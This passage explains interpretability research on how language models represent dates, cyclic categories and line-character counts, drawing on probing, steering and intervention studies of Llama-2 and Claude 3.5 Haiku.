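The model may not use a date that a probe can read from its activations, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some that track location or date. In Llama-2-7b, they fixed one of the date neurons at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. This changed the predicted decade in all three. But they fixed the neuron at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the model takes the date from the end of the title.

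Modell's steering experiment is closer to a test of that. It uses much of the same data and adds a vector from the fitted time curve to the hidden state at the last token of a title. It then measures how often Llama 2-7b gives a year within two years of the target. Across 1,400 works, this worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, as one would expect if the model had already transferred the date information from the title to later tokens. However, the added vector was 100 times the size of the fitted one, so the experiment shows that the model responds to a strong signal in this direction, but is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it.

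Štefánik and colleagues report an extreme case of a model failing to give an answer that can be read from its activations. The model answered only 5.9% of division problems correctly. In 94.4% of the problems it got wrong, a probe on at least one layer found the correct result. The probe had one attempt per layer, so this figure is generous, but the gap is still very large.

### Categories on a curve

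Modell's curves also suggest how one representation can encode both a quantity and a set of categories. If a timeline bends enough, a single flat boundary can separate a middle stretch, such as the 1970s, from the years on both sides, which is impossible on a straight line. Modell rotated the five most predictable functions of time so that each was close to zero for most years, and the resulting functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The same procedure with 32 functions of location produced many that were active mainly in a single US state.

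Linear probes predicted the five rotated time functions less accurately than the release date itself, with R² scores of 0.34 to 0.44. Even so, these functions weaken the contrast between a map and a set of membership features, because a surface that bends in the right places can have a direction for each state and still keep neighbouring states close together.

Days and months are categories with a cyclic order. Štefánik and colleagues fitted their sine-wave probe to the input vectors of all but one of the days, tested it on the missing one, and did the same for months. In every model, the probe identified six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months when they were left out. A probe with no information about the order would have little basis for placing a day that was left out of the fitting. The failures were always Monday and January, or Sunday and December when the researchers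 reversed the lists. They suspect that the probe itself has trouble with the first value in a list.

Input vectors show only how the categories are arranged at single tokens, not where a model represents the answer to "the day after Tuesday". For categories without a natural order, such as an athlete's sport, the probe with one direction per value remains the simplest description.

### A count at every token

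When a text has lines of limited width, a model that continues it has to judge whether the next word still fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to keep track of the number of characters since the last newline. With len for the number of characters in a token, and *s* for the position of that newline, the count at position *i* is

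$$c_i = \sum_{j=s+1}^{i} \mathrm{len}(\text{token}_j)$$

The Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, begins like this if each word and the space before it form one token:

| Token | Four | score | and | seven | years | ago | our |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length with space | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Count so far | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 34 |

The next word, "fathers", needs 8 characters including its space, but only 6 are left, so the line has to break. The count depends on many tokens, but none that come after the current one, so the model can compute it exactly at each token, and a final token has no special role.

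Gurnee and colleagues found that a linear regression on the hidden states could already predict the count after layer 1, with an R² of 0.985. When they averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. As they point out, a good linear fit doesn't mean the model represents the count along a straight line. They also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time and together give the position on the curve.

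The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the model distinguishes 10 characters from 15 better than 110 from 115. A logarithmic scale would have the same property, but the widening alone doesn't show that the scale is logarithmic.

A curve has practical advantages over a line. To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a line, the model would need very long vectors for the highest ones, and the rescaling inside each layer would undo much of that separation. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths. The model can also rotate a curve, which it uses to detect the end of the line. As a simplified picture, suppose the count *c* and the line width *k* are angles on the same circle. An attention head that rotates one of them by an offset ε gets the score

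$$\cos\left(\theta\,(k - c - \varepsilon)\right)$$

The score is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If each quantity were represented by a single number, the head could only multiply *k* by *c*, and that product does not peak near the end of the line. Claude uses several such heads with different offsets, which together estimate the remaining space more precisely.

Like other properties of a completed span, line width is represented at the end of the span, where the line's length becomes certain. Gurnee and colleagues found features for it at the newline tokens. The attention heads that detect the line boundary read the width from these tokens and compare it with the current count.

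Near its end, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting newlines, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers checked that the model uses the count it represents. Removing the six-dimensional space had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a newline. In one prompt, the true count at the last token was 42. When they replaced the part of the hidden state that represents 42 with the average for other counts, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

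Several attention heads together estimate the number of characters since the last newline. Each head effectively counts the tokens since the newline, multiplies by about four characters per token and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where counting may restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some of the heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model became much less likely to break the line.

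Claude has similar curves for row and column numbers in tables. Indentation and bracket depth, which Nanda listed in 2023 as features worth looking for, could be represented the same way. The bracket depth at a token is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed, so later text can't change it. This is an argument by analogy with character counts, and an experiment would have to check whether models keep bracket depth at every token or compute it only when closing a bracket.
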